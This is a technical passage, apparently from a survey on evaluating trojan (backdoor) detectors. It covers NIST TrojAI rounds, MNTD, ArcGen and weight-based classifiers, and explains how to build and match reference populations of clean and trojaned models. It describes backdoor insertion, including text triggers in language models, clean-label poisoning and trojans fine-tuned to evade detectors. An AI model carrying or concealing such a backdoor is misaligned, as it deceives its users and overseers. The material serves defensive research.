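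Trigger inversion takes more computation when a trigger works only on certain source classes. In a model with 25 classes, the search may have to cover 600 ordered pairs of source and target instead of 25 target labels. For a meta-classifier, the extra work is in building the population, which must contain enough examples of each kind of rule.

Some TrojAI models have several triggers, up to four. Each may have its own source and target class. For example, one polygon may turn class 2 into class 3 while another turns class 5 into class 1. Two triggers may also share a source class, as when a red polygon turns class 2 into class 3 and a blue one turns it into class 4. Reese and colleagues describe the limit of four as a practical compromise, because more triggers increase the risk of ordinary misclassification that a detector could mistake for a trojan.

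#### Triggers for other kinds of model

Object-detection models draw boxes around objects and label them, so a trojan can change the boxes as well as the labels. The TrojAI team built triggers that make a model delete a box, add a false one, move one or mislabel an object. In one example, a patch on a single zebra makes the model miss that animal but still detect the others. In these rounds, the team also added texture to the polygon triggers to make them harder to reconstruct.

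Text triggers were words or short phrases. In an early language-model round, models learned to answer a fixed phrase with a fixed response. This revealed the trojan, because a trojaned model given the first word of the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would supply the other two. In a later round, the trigger was still a fixed phrase, but the model answered the question correctly and then moved into an advertisement for an invented product. The models wrote new advertisements to suit each question, so a detector had no memorized response to extract.

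Several malware rounds used clean-label attacks, which MNTD's relabeling rule excludes. For classifiers that label PDF files harmless or malicious, the team identified the features that mattered most to a clean model and set between 3 and 30 of them to unusually common or unusually rare values. It applied this pattern only to harmless files and left their labels unchanged. It kept only the altered feature lists that it could turn back into valid PDFs.

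### Planned factors and random draws

In their MNIST experiment, Karra and colleagues used a full grid, training the same number of models at every combination of factor levels. A full grid makes comparisons easy, but the number of models grows quickly. One more factor with three levels would have raised the total from 2,160 models to 6,480.

NIST's image rounds are a compromise between a grid and jumbo learning, which sets no quota for any combination of factor levels. NIST controls a few factors, treats each level as a range (a "20%" patch covers between 16% and 24% of the sign) and draws everything else at random. Statisticians call this design "blocking".

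Quotas matter most in a small population. Suppose a defender can train only 72 trojaned models and cares equally about 12 combinations of factors. A planned design puts six models in each combination. Drawing each model's combination independently at random leaves at least one combination with two models or fewer about half the time. In a population of 2,048 trojaned models like MNTD's, each combination would get about 170, and chance shortages would hardly matter.

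Planning also makes it possible to find out why a detector fails. NIST plotted detector error in Round 1 against patch size, poisoning level and architecture, and saw no clear relationship with any of them, which was a reason to vary other factors in Round 2. For Round 11, held in September 2022, Reese and colleagues reported that the stronger detectors were more than 20% less accurate on trojaned models without a filter trigger than on those with one, even though the team had introduced filters partly to defeat patch searches.

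In Round 4, NIST let rain and fog vary freely, and so few models had heavy weather that Reese and colleagues concluded little about its effect. When NIST balanced the weather in Round 11, a small effect appeared. Detection accuracy was 86.7% for models with little or no fog and 83.9% for the rest. But some properties can't be set in advance, such as a model's accuracy, which results from training, so the team could only record it. Models with lower accuracy were harder to judge in Round 4, but those with higher accuracy were harder to judge in Round 11, and this conflict remains unexplained.

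Jumbo learning varies a trigger's appearance more than the TrojAI rounds do, using random pixel patterns and different levels of transparency. The polygons in the early image rounds have one flat color, and NIST's lists of factors for Rounds 1 to 3 don't include transparency, so a meta-classifier trained on those rounds alone would have no faint patches to learn from. The rounds vary much more than jumbo learning in what a trigger does, the networks that contain it and the scenes around it.

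A defender can combine the two methods by setting quotas for the properties most likely to matter, such as trigger type, the rule the trigger follows and the architecture, and then drawing pattern, position, transparency and poisoning rate at random within each group. Neither method can cover every possible attack. Reese and colleagues estimate that the main adjustable properties of Round 4 allowed about 900 million different models, and their analysis covered about 300 of them.

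### Sizes and splits

Over the whole program, the test team released 19,264 models, about half of them trojaned, totaling 3,258.6 GB. Total size is a poor guide to the number of models, since 24 language models from April 2024 take up 304.7 GB, while 714 small agents trained to cross a grid of lava take up 0.2 GB.

The team also had 28,235 leftover models, which occupy another 1,232.3 GB. Some missed the accuracy required for release, and others were surplus from training trojaned models in bulk. The final report doesn't separate the two groups, so the number of leftovers doesn't give a failure rate. More than half (15,464) come from one round on text sentiment classification, for which the team released 2,664 models.

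The table gives the number of models in each part of some of the rounds. A dash means the round had no holdout set.

| Round | Training | Test | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 (Round 1) | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Image classification, August 2020 (Round 2) | 1,104 | 144 | 144 |
| Image classification, February 2021 (Round 4) | 1,007 | 288 | 288 |
| Text sentiment, March 2021 | 1,656 | 504 | 504 |
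| Text sentiment, April 2021 | 48 | 480 | 480 |
| Image classification, September 2022 (Round 11) | 288 | 216 | 216 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 120 | 240 | – |
| Language models, October 2024 (detection) | 11 | 136 | – |
| Language models, October 2024 (trojan removal) | 2 | 21 | – |

These counts come from the final report. The catalog entry for the Round 4 training set, NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2020), lists 1,008 models, one more than the report does.

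A few labels are also wrong, because a software bug left some Round 1 models labeled "poisoned" without a trigger. NIST lists four of these in the training set and two in the test set on the dataset's page, but two in each set in a notice to participants. The label records what the software was supposed to do, so anyone building a population should still test every trojaned model with its trigger.

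NIST published the training models with their labels, and teams used them to develop detectors. NIST kept the test models on its own computers, where it ran the teams' submitted software and returned a score. A team could submit about every 12 hours and collect about 120 scores in two months, so it could gradually adjust a detector to the test set without seeing the test models. NIST held back a third set of models to measure this overfitting, and later ran detectors on it only when it saw a need.

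The test sets were secret, but NIST states that the Round 2 test models come from the same generating distribution as the training models. A test score therefore estimates only $R_{\text{ref}}$, the error on models made by the same procedure.

The training sets became much smaller over time, though not steadily. A round on network traffic in February 2024 had 48 training models, and its successor in March had 384. Reese and colleagues describe the overall reduction as intentional. With a thousand labeled examples, a team could do well by fitting a classifier to the peculiarities of one round, but the program's goal was methods that would work when a defender has few examples or none.

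In some later rounds, the program released one clean and one trojaned model. Two examples are too few to train a useful meta-classifier, because any feature that differs between them separates them perfectly. The pair could help a team adjust a detector it had already developed, for instance by setting its threshold for a new architecture. A team that wanted to use a meta-classifier in such a round had to train its own reference models or use models from earlier rounds.

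## Making clean and trojaned reference models differ only in the trojan

A meta-classifier learns whatever separates the clean reference models from the trojaned ones, and the trojan may not be the easiest difference to find. Suppose a defender trains every clean model for ten epochs (passes through the training data) and every trojaned model for twenty. A meta-classifier could then score perfectly on held-out reference models by detecting signs of longer training, but it would not be able to tell whether a vendor's model contains a trojan.

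Clean and trojaned reference models can differ by accident in ways that are hard to notice. Jumbo learning adds poisoned copies to the trojaned models' data, so in the digit experiments a clean reference model trains on 1,200 images and a trojaned one on 1,260 to 1,800. If both train for the same number of epochs, the trojaned model receives up to 50% more weight updates. That may make little difference to a query-based detector, but a weight-based one could rely on it. The defender can remove the difference by fixing the number of updates instead of the number of epochs.

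In symbols, let $b$ be a reference model's label and $z$ the list of its properties apart from the trojan, such as its number of updates, its starting weights and its accuracy on clean data. The defender wants

$$P(z \mid b=1) = P(z \mid b=0),$$

so that knowing $z$ is no help in guessing $b$. Matching the properties one at a time isn't quite enough, because a meta-classifier can combine several weak clues.

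### Matching accuracy, recipe, data and starting weights

Inserting a trojan can slightly lower a model's clean accuracy, so the defender has to match the clean and trojaned models on clean accuracy by choosing which finished models to keep. Setting a minimum isn't enough, because if the clean models score between 95% and 99% and the trojaned ones between 95% and 96%, every model passes a 95% minimum, but any model above 96% is certainly clean.

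Huster and colleagues built a small population in which clean and trojaned networks are equally accurate on average. They trained 400 fully connected and convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grayscale pictures of clothing, leaving some clean and giving the others either a checkerboard or a watermark trigger. The fully connected networks averaged 90% accuracy in all three groups, and the convolutional networks averaged 93%. Matching the averages removes the most obvious clue that a meta-classifier could use instead of the trojan itself, though the spread of accuracies could still differ between groups.

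The defender can match the other properties by training models in pairs. For each pair, the defender draws the learning rate, batch size, number of updates, data sample and starting weights once, then uses them to train one clean model and one trojaned model. If either model fails a quality check, the defender should discard both. The defender should also keep both models on the same side of the split between training and validation. Otherwise a weight-based detector might match a validation model to its partner by their shared starting weights and assign it the partner's label, which is always wrong because only one model in each pair is trojaned.

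The training recipe affects how well detectors work. Reese and colleagues pooled the judgments of 70 detectors on the 144 test models of an object-detection round from August 2022. The detectors were right about 94% of the time on models trained for fewer than four epochs and 75% of the time on the rest. They were right 92% of the time for batch sizes of up to four and 81% for larger batches. These figures suggest that a detector would pick up on a difference in recipe between clean and trojaned models, though they don't establish that there was one.

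### Confirming that the trojan works

When measuring the attack success rate of the trojaned models, the defender should run the same triggers on the clean models as a control, since the triggers should not affect those models' outputs.

Competitions have set high thresholds for how often a trigger must work. For TrojAI's April 2024 language-model round, a trojaned model had to respond to each of its triggers more than 95% of the time. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition in which one track required more than 97%. But an attacker may accept a much lower rate, since a trigger that works one time in five will still succeed often if thousands of people use the model, and it may need fewer poisoned examples.

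Reese and colleagues tested whether detectors built for strong trojans also find weak ones, using models that had missed the thresholds for trojan success in two rounds. In the August 2023 question-answering round, official trojaned models needed an F1 score above 0.75 out of 1 on triggered questions, whereas most of the weak ones scored between 0.1 and 0.4 and none exceeded 0.6. The researchers ran every detector submitted through March 2024 on the weak trojaned models and the original clean ones. The median drop in AUC was less than 0.05.

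The language-model round went differently. Four teams' detectors had a perfect AUC on the official test set. When the researchers replaced the trojaned models with ones whose triggers all worked less than 95% of the time, the detectors' scores varied widely, and the worst fell to about chance. This test used only 12 weak models, so the exact scores mean little, but it still shows that perfect detection of strong trojans doesn't guarantee detection of weaker ones.

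A defender should never relabel a model as clean because its trojan failed. The question-answering detectors could still recognize most such models, so putting them in the clean group would train a meta-classifier to treat traces of a trojan as harmless. It is safer to record each trojan's success rate and keep the models with weak trojans as a separate test group.

A strict threshold can also remove an entire kind of trojan. Reese and colleagues list 16 trojans that the organizers of another competition put into one image network. The eight with patches or image styles as triggers worked between 82% and 100% of the time. The other eight responded to everyday objects, such as a fork or a potted plant, and worked between 18% and 43% of the time. A population limited to trojans with success rates above 95% would contain none with object triggers.

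### Predicting the label from the training records

Once the population is complete, the defender can test the matching by trying to predict which models are trojaned without using their weights or outputs. The simplest test ranks the models by clean accuracy alone and computes the AUC. A fuller test fits a small classifier to everything in the training records (accuracy, final loss, epochs, learning rate, batch size, date, machine) and scores it on held-out models.

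The AUC should be close to 0.5, but how close depends on the number of models. For a single uninformative quantity measured on $n_1$ trojaned and $n_0$ clean models, the standard error of the AUC is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_0+n_1+1}{12\,n_0 n_1}}.$$

If the records are unrelated to the label, the AUC has a standard error of 0.041 with 100 models in each group, so an AUC of 0.57 could be chance. With 1,000 models in each group the standard error is 0.013, and an AUC of 0.57 would mean that the label can be partly predicted from the records.

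An AUC well below 0.5 is just as bad, as the 2022 competition accidentally showed. In its evasion track, teams built trojaned digit classifiers meant to escape MNTD and two detectors that used fixed rules, one based on accuracy and the other on specificity (whether a network ignores triggers that are slightly wrong). The organizers scored each entry by the highest AUC among the three detectors, so teams had a reason to push the fixed detectors' AUCs below 0.5. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that anyone could have caught those trojans by reversing the detectors' scores.

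Results from the same track give some idea of how much detectors gain from poor matching. On ordinary trojans, the best of the three detectors had an AUC of 0.941. The organizers also made trojaned networks by fine-tuning clean ones. They penalized drift from the clean networks and trained the trojaned ones to ignore incorrect triggers. On these networks, the best detector had an AUC of only 0.739. At least part of the earlier success therefore came from side effects that an attacker can reduce while keeping the trojan.

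Training records can't reveal a difference between clean and trojaned models that exists only in their weights. For the competition's final round, the organizers trained 1,000 digit networks, half of them trojaned by one of the best evasion methods. MNTD scored 0.498, but two teams separated the clean and trojaned networks perfectly, one of them with a classifier that takes the weights directly as input. Mazeika and colleagues take the success of weight-based methods as a sign that trojans are hard to insert without leaving traces in the weights. The unusual training procedure may also have left those traces.

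A defender could tell these explanations apart with sham models, which go through the whole trojan-insertion procedure, including training on triggered images, but with every image correctly labeled. If the detector flags the sham models, it has learned to recognize the procedure. Testing detectors on sham models would also help explain the question-answering result, where detectors may have recognized weak trojans or just the effects of poisoned training.

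### Clean models that behave as if trojaned

Even with perfect matching, some clean models have weaknesses that resemble trojans. The simplest example is a network that often confuses two road signs. A search for triggers will quickly find a small change that makes the network classify one sign as the other. Reese and colleagues report that teams had to write filters to discard such false alarms.

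Adversarial examples are harder to exclude. These are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make an already trained, clean model fail. Some alterations work on many different inputs, so they act much like triggers, although nobody trained the model to respond to them.

The TrojAI test team required high accuracy to limit ordinary errors and used adversarial training to limit adversarial examples. But adversarial training can also become a confounder. Reese and colleagues found that false alarms on clean models sometimes correlated with the level of adversarial training, so a defender who uses it should use the same levels for clean and trojaned models.

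A model can also learn a natural trojan, a trigger-like weakness that comes from its data rather than an attack. If a network's training images of cows nearly always show them on grass, it may treat grass as evidence of a cow. In the first version of TrojAI's botnet traffic round, the classifiers had access to the network addresses in each packet, a possible source of such shortcuts. The TrojAI team randomized the addresses in the second version so that the classifiers couldn't rely on them.

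In a reference population, a model with a natural trojan should keep its clean label, because the label records whether someone inserted a trojan. The defender should also keep such models in the population. Without them, the meta-classifier has no examples from which to learn that a natural weakness isn't an attack. A buyer may still want to reject such a model, since an attacker who finds the weakness can exploit it.

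Reese and colleagues write that the program overcame this problem with statistical methods and with patch attacks that probe clean models for weak points. But they also list reliable ways to tell natural trojans from deliberate ones as future research, so the problem seems only partly solved.

### Starting from random weights or from a shared base

Weight-based detection is harder on models trained from scratch than on models fine-tuned from one base, partly because the order of the units in a hidden layer is arbitrary. A layer with 64 units has $64!$ possible orderings, about $10^{89}$, and reordering the units along with their connections doesn't change the network's output. Training from scratch may produce any of these orderings, so the weight at a given position in one model needn't correspond to the weight at that position in another.

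Fine-tuned models tend to keep the base model's arrangement of units, so the defender can subtract the base and inspect what changed. Reese and colleagues report that trigger inversion, by contrast, worked better on models trained from scratch.

The TrojAI team preferred to train from scratch because this made the models more varied and the problem harder. It fine-tuned public models when training from scratch would have cost too much, as it did for all its large language models. Fine-tuning also matches a realistic attack in which someone downloads a popular model, adds a trojan and uploads the result under a similar name. The right choice for a defender depends on which models need checking. A population fine-tuned from one base is well suited to vetting other models derived from that base, but it gives little reason for confidence about a network trained from scratch.

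### Linear weight classification

The linear method of Huster and colleagues depends heavily on this choice. It requires all models in the population to have the same architecture. The method picks 1,000 weights from the 25 weight tensors (a network's separate blocks of parameters) that individually best distinguish clean from trojaned models, then fits a logistic regression to those weights.

Before selecting anything, the method subtracts the base and normalizes the result. For the $j$-th tensor $T_j$ of a model, with $T_j^{\text{base}}$ the same tensor in the base,

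$$\Delta_j = T_j - T_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{\Delta}_j = \frac{\Delta_j}{\operatorname{sd}(\Delta_j)},$$

where $\operatorname{sd}$ is the standard deviation of the tensor's entries.

If a tensor's three weights are $(0.50, -0.20, 0.10)$ in the base model and fine-tuning changes them to $(0.52, -0.20, 0.08)$, the difference is $(0.02, 0, -0.02)$. Dividing the difference by its standard deviation, 0.0163, gives $(1.22, 0, -1.22)$. A model that moved twice as far in the same direction, to $(0.54, -0.20, 0.06)$, gives the same result.

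Subtraction alone shifts every model by the same amount, so it can't make the two groups easier to separate with a linear rule. It helps because the normalization that follows then rescales the change in weights instead of the much larger original weights. As the example shows, this also removes one possible confounder, the overall distance a model moved, which tends to grow with longer training. The direction of the change can still depend on the training recipe.

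Models trained from scratch have no common base, so for these models Huster and colleagues sort the entries of each tensor by size. If one network has the weights $(0.9, -0.3)$ and another has the same two units in the opposite order, $(-0.3, 0.9)$, both become $(-0.3, 0.9)$. Sorting removes differences caused by the order of the units, but it also discards each weight's original position.

The table gives AUCs on the TrojAI test sets for the main version of the method, which doesn't sort, with and without base subtraction. The last column gives the best result from a competing method. Reese and colleagues reprint these results in the program's final report, so the two accounts count as one piece of evidence.

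| Round | Starting weights | Main version | No base subtraction | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | Pretrained | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | Pretrained | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 13, object detection | Pretrained | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| 14, agents crossing lava | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | Pretrained | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
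| 16, agents crossing lava, random layout | Random | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

One simple method did about as well as the detectors that teams had tailored to each round, or came fairly close, except in Round 13. Subtracting the pretrained base helped in Rounds 10, 11 and 15 but made no difference for the agents, which had no such base.

To study sorting, Huster and colleagues compared Round 11 with the 2022 competition, where they had 250 labeled models for each of four tasks.

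| Population | Architecture | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 competition, digits | Convolutional | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| 2022 competition, photographs in 10 classes | ResNet | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 2022 competition, photographs in 100 classes | ResNet | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2022 competition, traffic signs | Vision transformer | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Round 11 | MobileNet | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Round 11 | ResNet | 1.00 | 0.80 |
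| Round 11 | Vision transformer | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The pattern mostly fits the explanation about ordering. Sorting made the method work on three of the four 2022 tasks and made it worse on fine-tuned models. However, the sorted version scored 0.99 on the official Round 11 test set, as high as the unsorted one, so it is unclear how much sorting hurts performance. The unsorted method also worked well on the lava-crossing agents, which started from random weights, and Huster and colleagues don't explain why.

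Huster and colleagues describe all of the 2022 models as starting from random weights, but Mazeika and colleagues write that they made the trojaned networks by fine-tuning clean ones. Unless the clean networks went through a matching second stage of training, the high scores in the first four rows may partly reflect the extra training.

Round 13 shows the risk of relying on a shared recipe most clearly. Its training and test models came from different distributions and had different triggers, and the method's performance fell to chance. Its cross-entropy was 1.14, worse than the 0.69 from giving every model a 50% probability, so many of its errors were confident. The best competitor used a form of trigger inversion. Another weight-based detector, which used summary statistics, reached 0.75 according to Reese and colleagues, so the weights still held some usable information.

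Changing only the trigger did much less damage. With the Fashion-MNIST networks, Huster and colleagues trained the detector on one trigger and tested it on the other, using different clean models each time. The sorted version scored between 0.83 and 1.00, while the unsorted version scored between 0.45 and 0.63. But the training and test networks shared a dataset and a training process, so the detector could have relied on any trace that this process leaves in every trojaned model. Round 13 changed both the triggers and the distribution of models, so its result doesn't show which change was responsible. A more informative experiment would keep the trigger fixed and change only the training process, for example by training the test models at a different learning rate.

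## How many models are needed and what they cost

Most of the cost of a learned detector comes from training the reference models. Suppose a defender trains $N$ of them at $t_{\text{model}}$ each, fits the meta-classifier in $t_{\text{meta}}$, and then checks $K$ models at $t_{\text{check}}$ each. The total computing time is

$$C(K) = N\,t_{\text{model}} + t_{\text{meta}} + K\,t_{\text{check}}.$$

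Here $N$ has to include the models that fail a quality check. When Karra and colleagues put their lambda trigger at random places, only 8 of 15 models passed. At that rate, a defender who wants 2,048 trojaned models has to train 3,840.

Xu and colleagues timed MNTD on handwritten digits using one RTX 2080 graphics card. Each reference model took about 12 seconds and the meta-classifier took 125 seconds, so the whole preparation took

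$$4{,}096 \times 12 + 125 = 49{,}277 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 13.7 hours. This leaves out the 512 validation models, which add about 1.7 hours. Once the detector is ready, checking a model takes 2.6 milliseconds.

### When the population pays for itself

A method such as Neural Cleanse needs no population but repeats its whole search for every model. If each search takes $t_{\text{other}}$, the learned detector becomes cheaper after

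$$K^{*} = \frac{N\,t_{\text{model}} + t_{\text{meta}}}{t_{\text{other}} - t_{\text{check}}}$$

models. Xu and colleagues measured 57.21 seconds per digit model for Neural Cleanse, which puts the break-even point at about 861 models, or 969 with the validation models included. The operator of a model marketplace might check that many digit classifiers, but a company that buys a few models a year won't.

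With a smaller population of 128 clean and 128 trojaned models, preparation takes at most 3,197 seconds, and MNTD breaks even at about 56 models.

These figures apply to one task. A defender who also wants to check traffic-sign models needs a second population, which has its own break-even point. Neural Cleanse runs a search for each class, so it gets slower as the number of classes grows, and the break-even point for another task could be higher or lower.

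The version of MNTD with secret random weights, designed to resist attackers who know the detector, takes longer to check each model because the defender has to tune the queries again after every new draw of weights. If retuning takes about as long as the original 125 seconds, using a fresh draw for each model takes more than twice as long as Neural Cleanse, and the time spent training the reference population is never recovered. Xu and colleagues suggest using one draw for a whole batch of models. With at least three models in a batch, the time per model would be shorter than with Neural Cleanse.

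### How detection improves with more models

Xu and colleagues also varied the population size for patch trojans in digit and photograph classifiers. They report good AUCs with only 128 clean and 128 trojaned reference models, and further gains as the population grew. The full population is 16 times as large, so most of the 13.7 hours went toward improving a detector that already worked. The population includes models with patch trojans, so this result applies only to an attack the detector was trained on.

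The TrojAI program produced two other results on population size. Reese and colleagues report that TopoTrigger, which reconstructs possible triggers and then classifies them with a trained network, gained about 10% in accuracy for every tenfold increase in training models. If that rate held steady, doubling the population would add about 3%. On Fashion-MNIST, the sorted version of Huster and colleagues' linear weight classifier exceeded an AUC of 0.95 with only 20 training models. That population had two triggers and two small architectures, so 20 models could cover much of its variety.

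*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) compares detectors using training pools of 28 and 180 models. It tests ULPs only with the larger pool, because a meta-classifier needs many examples. For the small pool, the researchers drew 28 models from the 180 at random, repeated this 500 times and averaged the results. A defender can use the same procedure to measure how much a detector's score depends on which models are in a small population. Refitting MNTD takes about two minutes, so dozens of repetitions are practical once the reference models exist.

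### Larger models, smaller populations

MNTD's digit models take unusually little compute to train. For ArcGen, Yang and colleagues trained 256 clean and 256 trojaned models for each of three seen architectures, or 1,536 per dataset. At an average of 15 minutes per model, this took 48 hours on eight RTX 4090 cards. Training the ArcGen detector took another 3.54 hours, compared with 0.52 hours for MNTD and 5.81 for ULPs on the same traffic-sign task.

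Reese and colleagues put the training time for TrojAI's simpler models, such as image classifiers, at 5 to 10 hours on an A100 GPU. The table applies that figure to the Round 1 training set.

| Population | Models | Time per model | Total time on one card |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD, digits | 4,096 | 12 seconds | 13.7 hours |
| ArcGen, one dataset | 1,536 | 15 minutes | 384 hours |
| TrojAI Round 1 training set | 1,000 | 5 to 10 hours | 5,000 to 10,000 hours |

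The GPUs in the last two rows are also much faster than the RTX 2080, so the difference in computation is larger than the difference in hours. Training a population of TrojAI image classifiers as large as MNTD's would take a single A100 between two and five years.

Long training times have led research groups to train fewer models. Yang and colleagues cut the population to 128 models per seen architecture for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Xu and colleagues had earlier used only 64 per architecture for a cat-and-dog task drawn from ImageNet. They give the total as 640 for five architectures, although 64 for each would make 320. They expected more models to improve the result, but based this on their experiments with digits and small photographs.

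The full ArcGen study used 16,896 models, including the ones under test. If every model had taken 15 minutes, the study would have taken 22 days on all eight cards. A defender wouldn't need most of these models, but a researcher testing several attacks on several architectures would.

ArcGen is meant to save training time by reusing one population for architectures it doesn't contain. Training 512 models for each new architecture would take 128 hours on one card, so ArcGen, which takes 384 hours, is worthwhile from the fourth architecture onward if the defender can accept its lower accuracy on some unseen architectures. A task with a different number of classes still requires a new detector.

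Language models are the extreme case. TrojAI released 12 training models for its April 2024 round and 11 for the detection round that October. The program kept these sets small partly on purpose, but the models are also large. Those in the April round average 12.7 GB each, so storing 4,096 of them would take about 52 terabytes, and training them would add to the cost.

### More features than models

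A network may have millions of weights, and a dozen reference models are far too few to show which weights matter. Suppose six of 12 reference models are trojaned, and the defender measures a feature unrelated to trojans. The six models with the highest values are equally likely to be any of the $\binom{12}{6} = 924$ possible sets of six. Two of these sets, all the trojaned models or all the clean ones, separate the two groups perfectly. About one unrelated feature in 462 will therefore look like a perfect detector, so the defender should expect more than 2,000 among a million such features.

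There are about $10^{35}$ ways to label 60 of 120 models as trojaned and the rest as clean, so no single useless feature is likely to separate the two groups. But a linear classifier that combines at least 119 features can nearly always separate 120 models perfectly, even if the labels are random. The method of Huster and colleagues uses 1,000 weights and had between 120 and 288 training models in each of the six TrojAI rounds it was tested on, so a perfect score on those training models would mean very little.

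The defender has to test such a detector on held-out models and choose the features without using those models. If the defender picks the 1,000 best weights using the whole population and only then sets some models aside, the held-out score will be too high, because the labels of the held-out models influenced the choice.

A large training set doesn't rule out overfitting either. TrojAI's Round 4 had 1,007 training models, yet Reese and colleagues describe three early submissions by one team that did very well on those models but poorly on the test and holdout sets. The team's next submission did worse on the training models but better on the other two sets.

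#### Weight statistics in seven rounds

One of the program's teams, ICSI, kept the number of features down by giving a standard classifier, such as a random forest, summary statistics for each layer or channel instead of individual weights. Reese and colleagues report these results:

| Round | Task | Training models | AUC | Cross-entropy | Time to check all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Malware detection | 120 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 10 minutes |
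| 13 | Object detection | 121 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 34 hours |
| 14 | Agents crossing lava | 238 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 10 minutes |
| 15 | Question answering | 120 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 50 minutes |
| 16 | Agents crossing lava, random layout | 222 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 17 minutes |
| 17 | Malware detection | 120 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 12 minutes |
| 18 | Malware detection | 48 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 9 minutes |

The training-set sizes for the three malware rounds are based on the assumption that TrojAI numbered its rounds in date order. If it did, the round with the lowest AUC had the fewest training models. That round's cross-entropy was 0.97, worse than the 0.69 from giving every model a 50% chance of being trojaned.

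The number of training models can't explain the poor result in Round 13, because the same approach did well in Rounds 12 and 15 with almost the same number. One possible cause is the mismatch between Round 13's training and test models. Another is that the team extracted many more features, including eigenvalues for many weight tensors. The extra features are also why the checks took 34 hours, so weight-based detection isn't always fast.

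#### The effect of model size

The ICSI team also varied the size of the networks while keeping the dataset and trigger type fixed, and found that detection became less accurate as the networks grew. Reese and colleagues suggest that trojans are harder to detect in a large network because many tiny changes to its weights can add up to a strong response. A small network needs larger changes to individual weights, which are easier to find.

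They also name two confounders. A larger network yields more features, so the classifier needs more training models to avoid overfitting. The networks also differed in architecture, and trojans may leave clearer traces in some designs than in others. The experiment therefore can't distinguish whether the trojans were harder to detect or whether the population was too small for the number of features. A cleaner version would widen a single architecture step by step, keep the number of features constant, and repeat the test with several population sizes.

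Size clearly isn't decisive across tasks. Judging by the storage each round uses, the question-answering models in Round 15 were about twice as large as the object detectors in Round 13, but the AUC was 0.95 in Round 15 and 0.75 in Round 13. Reese and colleagues argue that the deciding factor is how much spare capacity a network has after learning its main task. That could explain such exceptions, but spare capacity is much harder to measure than size.

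### Cheaper populations

The simplest way to reduce compute is to train fewer models, but this leaves less variety among the trojans. With 32 trojaned models per architecture, as in the cat-and-dog experiment, jumbo learning produces only about six with full-image triggers. The defender also needs enough held-out models to measure how well the detector works. With 16 clean and 16 trojaned held-out models, the AUC of a detector that guesses at random has a standard error of 0.10, so even a score of 0.7 could be due to chance.

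*Prompting the Unseen* needs only about 20 reference models because it does more work on each one. Its detector, BProm, learns a visual prompt for every model, an addition to the input image that adapts the model to a different, clean dataset. The meta-classifier then uses the adapted models' outputs. The model under test also needs a prompt, so BProm moves some of the computation from preparing the population to checking each model, which suits a defender with few models to check.

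A defender can also train each reference model on less data. ArcGen's defender has 45% of the training set, or 27,000 digits, while MNTD's has 1,200. With the same network and number of epochs, training on ArcGen's share would take more than 22 times as long. Yang and colleagues chose the larger share because models trained on little data may behave unpredictably, which makes their features harder to analyze. On small color photographs, their clean reference models averaged 89.4% accuracy and the models under test averaged 89.6%. In MNTD's experiments, the gap between reference models and models under test was 22 percentage points.

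It isn't clear how much this closer match helps. Both populations included small convolutional photograph classifiers with patch trojans. On models of this type, MNTD had an AUC of 0.92 in its original tests and 0.68 in tests by Yang and colleagues. The later population had better reference models, but only 512 of this type instead of 4,096, and it included two other architectures. The models under test were also more accurate, so the comparison can't show which change lowered the score.

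Fine-tuning a public model takes much less compute than training one from scratch, but the resulting population is mainly useful for checking other models derived from the same base.

Finally, a defender can download a public population instead of training one, but somebody else has then chosen the task, the triggers and the training recipe. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) tested a meta-classifier on 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI's Round 9, half of them trojaned. It correctly labeled all the clean models and 69% of the trojaned ones. When the researchers trained their own trojaned models at different intensities, aggressive training helped trojans evade the meta-classifier, while conservative training worked better against PICCOLO, a trigger-inversion method. A good score on the public models therefore gives limited assurance about an attacker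 who trains differently. The attacker can also download the same population, fit a similar detector and train a trojaned model to evade it.

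## Setting up a test on unseen attacks, datasets and architectures

To test whether a detector generalizes, the defender has to leave an attack, dataset or architecture out of the reference population, then score the detector on models that use it. How to interpret the result depends on which of these the defender left out.

### Choosing what to hold out

The defender first lists the factors that vary between models: the trigger, the insertion method, the attacker's goal, the training data, the architecture and the training recipe. Nobody can test every variation. Reese and colleagues counted about 50 recorded parameters in an average TrojAI round, with about 107 possible values each. The defender therefore has to pick the few factors most likely to differ in the models that will need checking.

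For each of these factors, the defender removes one level from the population, such as every warping attack or every MobileNet, and tests the meta-classifier on models with that level. To hold out an architecture or a dataset, the defender removes its clean models as well as its trojaned ones. If clean MobileNets stayed in the population, the meta-classifier could learn what they look like, and the test would be too easy.

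A held-out dataset should have the same number of classes as the others, because a basic query-based detector only works with a fixed number of classes. Yang and colleagues met this condition by training detectors on models for ten ImageNet classes and testing them on models for ten other classes.

Most of this takes little compute once the models exist. Suppose a defender has models from five attack families on four architectures. Holding out each family, each architecture and each family-architecture pair in turn requires 5 + 4 + 20 = 29 refits of the meta-classifier but no new reference models. At 125 seconds per refit, the time MNTD needed on digits, all 29 would take about an hour.

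### New pixels and new attack families

A patch with new random pixels is a weak test of generalization to unseen attacks. It still covers at most 25 pixels, sends every input to one target label, and gets into the network through poisoned training data. A meta-classifier could do well just by recognizing networks that react strongly to small local patches. Testing on more patches can't show whether it relies on this, but testing on a model trojaned by warping would, because that model has no patch.

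Xu and colleagues also tested five new trigger shapes, including an apple and a heart. These shapes change many more pixels than the patches in the population, which makes the test harder, but they fit the same trigger equation and use the same label rule and method of insertion. The tests on all-to-all relabeling and on attacks that don't alter the original dataset differ more from the population, because they hold out an entire label rule and an entire method of insertion, respectively.

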